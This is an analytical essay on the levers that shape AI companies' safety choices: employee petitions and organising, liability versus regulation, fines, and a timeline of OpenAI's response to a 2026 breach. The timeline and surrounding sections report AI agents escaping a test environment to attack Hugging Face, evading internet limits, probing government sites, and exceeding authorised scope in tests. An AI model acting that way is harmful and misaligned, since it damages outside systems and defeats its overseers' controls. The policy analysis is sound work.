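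*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew more signatures, partly because it demanded less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises this wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" a risk of human extinction.

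Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The two companies conceded little by welcoming it. Amodei had signed the letter, and Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face had already led him to say that developers might have to slow down.

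The letter may have mattered more to the people who signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A researcher who privately wanted a slower pace could now see that more than a thousand others took the idea seriously. Jacob Coxon signed it six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, and several of the colleagues who then publicly supported him had signed it too.

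Two days after Coxon's resignation, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help employees collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Alexander says the coalition already supports interested employees and is studying ways to organise. Neither account gives a membership figure or describes anything the group has won.

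By October, OpenAI's staff were claiming more concrete successes. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25m to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting bills on transparency in Illinois and independent audits in California. OpenAI says its positions are based on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and safety incidents, and wanted to influence rules that now looked inevitable.

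The cancelled donation is better evidence than the support for the bill, because Brockman gave up a specific plan that employees had opposed. A company gives up much less by supporting a bill that may pass anyway. But neither change necessarily increased safety investment, and the same is true of the five cases in the table. None of the letters demanded a particular number of safety staff or a share of computing power. Alexander suggests demands that would be easier to check, such as admitting evaluators with employee-level access by a fixed date, or publishing how the company divides its computing power.

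### What AI staff think

A petition shows how many people agree with its text, but not how many disagree, haven't heard of it or are afraid to sign. Andrew Trask divided the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* by the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. thezvi gives his results:

| Company | Share who signed | LinkedIn headcount | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
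| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The figure for Anthropic looks about right, since its prospectus put the workforce at roughly 5,300 two months later. The figure for OpenAI is probably too low. Press reports said it had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, which would put the share between 4% and 8%. The figure for Google mixes two groups, because some signatories work outside DeepMind. The shares were small in any case, although thezvi points out that a much larger proportion of the best-known researchers signed.

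There seems to be no published survey of frontier developers' staff with a known sample and response rate. The nearest substitutes are surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences, many of whom work at universities. Grace and colleagues surveyed these researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5%. About 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be better for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and the rest chose the current speed.

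In an earlier survey, carried out by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, 68% of the 524 respondents said AI safety deserved a higher priority. The response rate was 17%, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026. An independent body could do better by sending the same anonymous survey to a random sample of staff at each company and publishing how many replied.

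### Objections to employee power

One objection to employees acting together is that AI researchers are unelected, and a small group of highly paid scientists could block a decision that a government or the public wants. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Company executives are unelected too, but that doesn't justify giving their staff a veto. The objection is strongest when employees try to settle a political question themselves, and weakest when they ask for information or public rules. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he wants democratic institutions to decide the pace of AI, which he says they can't do unless companies tell the public more.

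Employees also own shares, so they may support general statements about safety but oppose a costly delay at their own company. Some could use safety as an argument for protecting their jobs from automation. That motive would not make a demand for better oversight wrong, but a company might get its researchers to drop the demand by guaranteeing their jobs, without reducing the danger.

Employees also disagree about the goal. Among the OpenAI staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down, while Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan for one. Joshua Carroll, an organiser at Google, told KQED that he became active because of the use of Google's technology in Gaza. An organisation that takes up every cause may lose members who share only one of them. A narrower demand is easier to agree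 on, but it can become so modest that employers are happy to sign it, as happened with *Pacing the Frontier*.

AI itself may be the greatest threat to employees' leverage. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems halve what the imaginary company would lose when a researcher leaves, from $20m to $10m. It would then take six researchers instead of three to make the company invest the adequate $230m. AI agents might also keep some of the work going during a strike. Alexander thinks researchers could start to become obsolete as early as 2027 and urges them to organise soon.

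That date is speculative, and the people who supervise automated research could become harder to replace even as the company needs fewer of them. But employees who have leverage now should try to win commitments that will last even if they lose it. Google could withdraw its promise about weapons because no one outside the company had the power to enforce it. A contract with independent evaluators, or support for a law, would be harder for a company to abandon than a promise.

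## Choosing and combining the levers

The levers depend on one another. Employees need contracts and laws to make their gains last. A court can award damages only if somebody finds out what happened, and a regulator may not find out unless an employee reports it. So it makes sense to start from the harm one wants to prevent, and then choose levers that make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Five questions about a harm

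1. What exactly could go wrong? "An AI accident" is too vague. A chatbot that encourages self-harm and a model that helps someone build a weapon call for different measures, even if the same company makes both.
2. Who would bear the harm? Customers can pay for safety or leave. Strangers need a right to sue or a rule that protects them.
3. Who would know about the danger first? If it is the victims, lawsuits can bring the facts out. If it is the employees, they need protection and someone to tell. If nobody would know, testing has to come first.
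4. Could the company pay for the harm? If not, the threat of damages loses much of its force, and something has to restrain the company beforehand.
5. Would rivals gain if the company were careful? If so, the measure should cover them too.

The answers can change as a product develops. Before release, only employees and testers know much about a model. After millions of people have used it, customers may have found faults that the company's staff missed.

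### Lawsuits or rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation.

The first is who knows more about the risk. If a company understands the danger and the possible precautions better than officials do, liability has the advantage, because it lets the company choose the precautions. AI developers usually know more. But their lead is smaller for dangers they don't understand themselves, and an agency that receives incident reports from every developer may notice a pattern that no single company can see.

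Regulation also has the advantage over liability if the company couldn't pay for all the harm it caused or would be likely to escape a lawsuit.

The last test is administrative cost. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise only after someone gets hurt, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. For AI, the cost of inspection depends on which companies the rule covers. Inspecting a handful of frontier developers could cost little compared with the damage they might do, but inspecting every business that runs a chatbot would cost far more.

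Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and to directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. The same tests support using liability for a chatbot's everyday mistakes and regulation for catastrophic risks.

Many harms fall between these extremes, and for them combining liability and regulation can be better than using either alone. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) models a situation where regulators don't know enough to set the right standard for every company, and companies expect to avoid paying for some of the harm they do. In that situation, using both is generally best.

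Suppose there are two versions of the imaginary company. Without any safety spending, one has a 5% chance of the $10bn accident and the other a 20% chance. A regulator can't tell them apart, so it has to give both the same rule. Victims recover their losses only half the time, so liability makes each company count only $5bn of the harm.

| Measure | 5% company invests | 20% company invests | Investment plus expected harm, both companies |
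|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $92m | $230m | $722m |
| The best single rule alone | $253m | $253m | $705m |
| Liability and a $161m minimum | $161m | $230m | $691m |
| The adequate level for each | $161m | $300m | $661m |

(Illustration, not an estimate.)

The regulatory minimum raises safety spending at the less dangerous company, which would otherwise spend too little, and liability leads the more dangerous company to spend more than the minimum. With liability in place, the regulator can set a lower minimum than it would if it relied on regulation alone.

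### Adding customers and employees

The same tests apply to pressure from customers. Shavell notes that liability would be unnecessary if customers knew the risks perfectly, because they would pay less for a dangerous product. AI customers rarely know that much. The threat of losing customers is also limited, as damages are, because a company can lose no more than its whole business. The company escapes this pressure if the harm falls on strangers or customers never learn of it. The main advantage of customer pressure is that it doesn't require a court or an agency, though each customer may have to repeat the same product tests.

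Employees' main strength as a lever is their knowledge. They can also put pressure on a company before an accident, so their influence doesn't depend on whether the company could afford the damages. But a company can escape this pressure by dividing the work so that few people see the whole danger, or by replacing those who object.

Pressure from employees costs the public almost nothing, but the employees can lose a great deal. Someone who loses a job over a warning bears most of the loss, while strangers get most of the benefit, so we should expect too few warnings. Shavell describes a similar problem with lawsuits. A victim decides whether to sue by comparing the likely compensation with the legal bill, and has no reason to count the accidents the lawsuit might prevent elsewhere.

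### The levers compared

The entries below are rough judgements, and each assumes that people use the lever competently.

| Lever | Harm to users | Harm to outsiders | Catastrophe | Speed | Information needed | Resistance to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and investors | Good for visible faults | Weak | Very weak | Days to months | Buyers must be able to compare safety | Weak if the riskier model is better or cheaper |
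| Liability | Good if victims can prove the cause | Good for identifiable victims | Weak beyond the company's assets | Usually years | Courts must establish what happened | Good if rivals face the same law |
| Regulation | Good for known dangers | Good | Best, if it acts before training or release | Years to pass, days to enforce a stop order | Officials must judge the risk in advance | Good if it covers every developer |
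| Agreements between competitors | Limited | Moderate | Useful for gaining time | Weeks to months | Each company must be able to check the others | Good until one company cheats or stays out |
| One employee | Moderate | Moderate | Useful as a warning | Hours to weeks | The employee often has it already | Weak |
| Employees together | Moderate | Moderate | Useful for delaying a project | Days to months | Staff must share what they know | Better if they act at several companies |

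Regulation rates best overall, but it also depends most on officials knowing something that nobody can yet measure well. It is also slow to start, so employees and customers can press for changes while legislators work on a law.

### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed user to hurt himself. He and his family bear the harm, and the company can afford to compensate them, so liability should be the main lever. The company probably has the conversation on its servers, while the family may have only his phone, so a rule should support liability by making the company keep such records and give them to the court. Parents and schools can add pressure by choosing another product.

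Liability works less well when many people each lose a little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that bad tax advice from a chatbot costs 100,000 users $300 each. The total is $30m, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $300. Shavell shows that victims may not sue in such cases even when a very cheap precaution would have prevented the harm. A regulator, or a lawyer who can bring one claim for all the users, can solve this problem.

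The situation is different when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, because the victim is an outsider but capable. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a computer worm that a model created during testing and that escaped and damaged millions of machines. They thought existing law might make the developer pay for its carelessness.

One obstacle to such a claim is that the victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried out the attack. Had OpenAI kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have found out. Requiring developers to report such incidents promptly to the victim would therefore make liability more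 effective.

A victim may also have reasons not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malice doesn't rule out a negligence claim, but the two companies were working together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence. A regulator should be able to investigate even if the victim is satisfied. Careful testing slows a developer down, so rules for test environments should apply to its rivals as well.

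In the third case, an accident does more damage than any company could pay for. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or undesirable. A company might therefore not have to pay even what it could afford. The main levers have to be rules backed by the power to stop training or release, and agreements that give developers time to meet those rules. Employees and embedded evaluators can warn of dangers.

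A fee is another possibility, because a government can charge it before any accident. Shavell mentions taxes that depend on expected harm, which don't require a company to have enough assets to pay for the accident itself. The imaginary company already counts $3bn of the $10bn harm. The government could charge it for the other $7bn, multiplied by the probability of the accident. The fee would be $233m at a 3.3% risk and $70m at a 1% risk, so the company would have a reason to invest the full $230m in safety. If the government could detect only half of the risk, the company would still invest $187m. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

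A fee suits losses that a society can absorb. It would be a poor way to control a risk of extinction, because a company could pay the fee and still take the risk.

### How the levers help one another

If employees could safely report a breach of the $230m spending rule, and this raised the imaginary company's chance of being caught from 20% to 50%, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $250m to $100m. Whistleblower protection can therefore partly make up for the low fines in American state laws. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

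Employees help courts in a similar way. A plaintiff who has to show that a company ignored a danger needs to know what its staff had found and whom they told. A written warning to a manager can establish both.

Rules and lawsuits also reinforce each other, since proof that a company broke a rule helps people who sue it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the threat of a lawsuit is especially valuable when regulators struggle to detect breaches. They also argue that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one central agency, though a rich company could try to influence both.

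A good audit can support several levers at once. Buyers can use it to compare products, an insurer can use it to set a premium that falls with the risk, and a court can use it to decide whether the company knew of a fault. But if everyone relies on the same auditor, one mistake can mislead them all, so insurers and large customers should still do some of their own checks.

### When obeying the rules becomes a defence

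Levers can also weaken each other, as when a legislature makes obeying a safety rule a complete defence in court.

Suppose a rule requires the imaginary company to invest $150m, while full liability would make it invest $230m. If complying with the rule were a complete defence against liability, the company would invest only $150m. The risk would be 2.2% instead of 1%, and the total cost to society, counting investment and expected harm, would be about $43m higher. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The defence wouldn't cause this harm if the rule already required $230m, but a legislator can't easily know whether it does.

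The best argument for a defence applies to products that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. Liability might drive a useful vaccine off the market, for example, so it can make sense to protect a manufacturer that a regulator has already checked. A compromise is to let victims sue a company that followed the rules but limit what they can recover. In AI, a defence would be easier to justify for a low-risk medical tool that a regulator has examined closely than for a frontier model whose developer wrote its own safety framework.

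### When a fine replaces a conscience

A fine can also make people feel that they have paid for permission. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children whose parents collected them late.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres began to charge parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published figures.

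| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something worse until they learned that they would only be charged 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would work.

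*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the study in ten centres, and lateness again rose after the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The increase was larger among families who had often been late before. This supports the original result, but the same researchers ran both studies.

Fines worked better in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced them at 32 municipal centres in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. It charged more for longer delays and to parents with higher incomes, and could exclude a child in extreme cases. Other things may have changed between the two years, but the French fines clearly did not have the same effect as the Israeli ones.

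The idea has also had mixed results outside real day-care centres. In an online survey about late pick-ups, fines made people say they would be late less often, though saying so is easier than being on time. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) describes an experiment that paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Having to pay the partner for this made no difference on average, because people who generally cared about others became less reliable and more selfish people became more reliable. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, the people who cared about others became more reliable, perhaps because paying no longer felt like a fair exchange.

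It isn't clear whether fines paid to the state or damages paid to victims better preserve people's sense of duty. The point above may favour fines, but *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2023) found that people took less care under fines than under damages of the same size when the fines went to a good cause, so where the money goes can matter.

None of these experiments involved companies, whose managers are used to treating costs as costs. The effect is more likely among employees. Earlier, the imaginary company's 2,000 employees demanded extra pay for risk, which raised its exposure from $3bn to $5bn and its safety investment to $161m. Suppose a new fine adds $1bn to the exposure, but the employees decide that the government has dealt with the danger and stop asking for the extra pay. The exposure falls to $4bn and the investment to $139m. A fine that added $7bn would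 raise the investment to $230m even if no employee cared any more. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

Legislators can reduce this danger by treating a breach as forbidden rather than as something a company may pay to do. Explaining who could get hurt probably helps, as does letting the regulator suspend a model if the company keeps paying fines and continues the breach. Small fines for serious breaches are the worst choice, because they deter little and may suggest that the breach doesn't matter much.

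### From the Hugging Face breach to a shelved release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems. The table lists what OpenAI did next and why, so readers can see which pressures came before a real company's decisions. The entries up to 18 August come from OpenAI's own posts. Reuters reported the shelved release, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

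| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What had just happened | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Announced strict controls on its research systems | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement | To limit the danger while it fixed the vulnerabilities |
| By 28 July | Deactivated the unreleased prototype involved | OpenAI was still reviewing the breach | None stated |
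| 7 August | Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Its own early evidence on Astra's hacking ability | Astra might have reached the "Critical" level |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest run | The breach, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research | To secure its systems, extend monitoring and gather evidence of alignment |
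| 28 August | Ended the hold on the largest run | Technical reports on the breach, two days earlier | It had wanted more evidence before proceeding |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | The hold had ended six days earlier | It presented the model as a major advance |
| 20–25 September | Stopped one training run, then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools | An agent had got round limits on internet access | It needed more safeguards before resuming |
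| 28 September (date of report) | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The pause a few days earlier | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI also paused some work immediately after the breach by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Its August post gives no exact date for the pause. The company restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed each type of work separately.

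The first public pressure came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in its July account of the breach that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. By the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hugging Face had told the public and the authorities about an attack by an unknown AI agent, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI might have disclosed the breach without this pressure.

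The posts of 21 July and 18 August mention no lawsuit, lost customer or government order as a reason for the restrictions. Such worries may still have played a part, since a company has little reason to advertise them. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, because the models had moved through its own research systems before they reached Hugging Face.

The August pause is harder to explain, because OpenAI gave several reasons for it. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, the breach alone might have led to a shorter pause, or to the same one. Employees at several companies had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. We can't tell from the order of events how much each of these mattered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause on the day OpenAI announced it, but attributed the claim to the company, so the report doesn't independently confirm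 it.

OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. Because pausing is the default, an employee doesn't have to win an argument with a manager while a model may be attacking something. Outsiders can't tell how often staff have paused an activity under this rule.

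Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted, in its technical report of 26 August, that it had missed or failed to act on several signs of models exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI therefore had the relevant information before any outsider could have used it. This is a good argument for internal alarms and employee protections, although the admission doesn't show that any employee understood the danger and kept quiet.

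METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what went wrong in the preceding weeks. An agreement with evaluators should let them follow the evidence back to earlier events.

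The pauses did not stop OpenAI from releasing products. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release might have come sooner without the summer's restrictions, but OpenAI's posts don't include the original schedule.

Pressure on OpenAI grew in September, when Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, but even the immediate cause of that month's pause is unclear. OpenAI pointed to the agent that got round its internet limits on 20 September, while AP linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The September escape might mean that August's safeguards had failed, that better monitoring had caught something OpenAI would previously have missed, or both.

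OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence in the sequence that safety tests can change a commercial decision, because the company gave up a release it had planned for the following month. The tests came directly before the decision, and OpenAI gave them as its reason. But managers also had to decide how seriously to take the results. After July, releasing a model that had exceeded its authority in tests could have led to another public accident, and the test results would have helped anyone who sued. OpenAI might have released a model with the same results a year earlier. It might also have shelved Astra without any outside pressure, out of concern for the people the model could hurt.

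The internal record of the decision would help settle this. An evaluator with access to it could find out who first proposed shelving the model, whether managers had considered releasing it with restrictions, and what they expected the delay to cost. The evaluator could also check what the company did with any earlier model that had failed similar tests.
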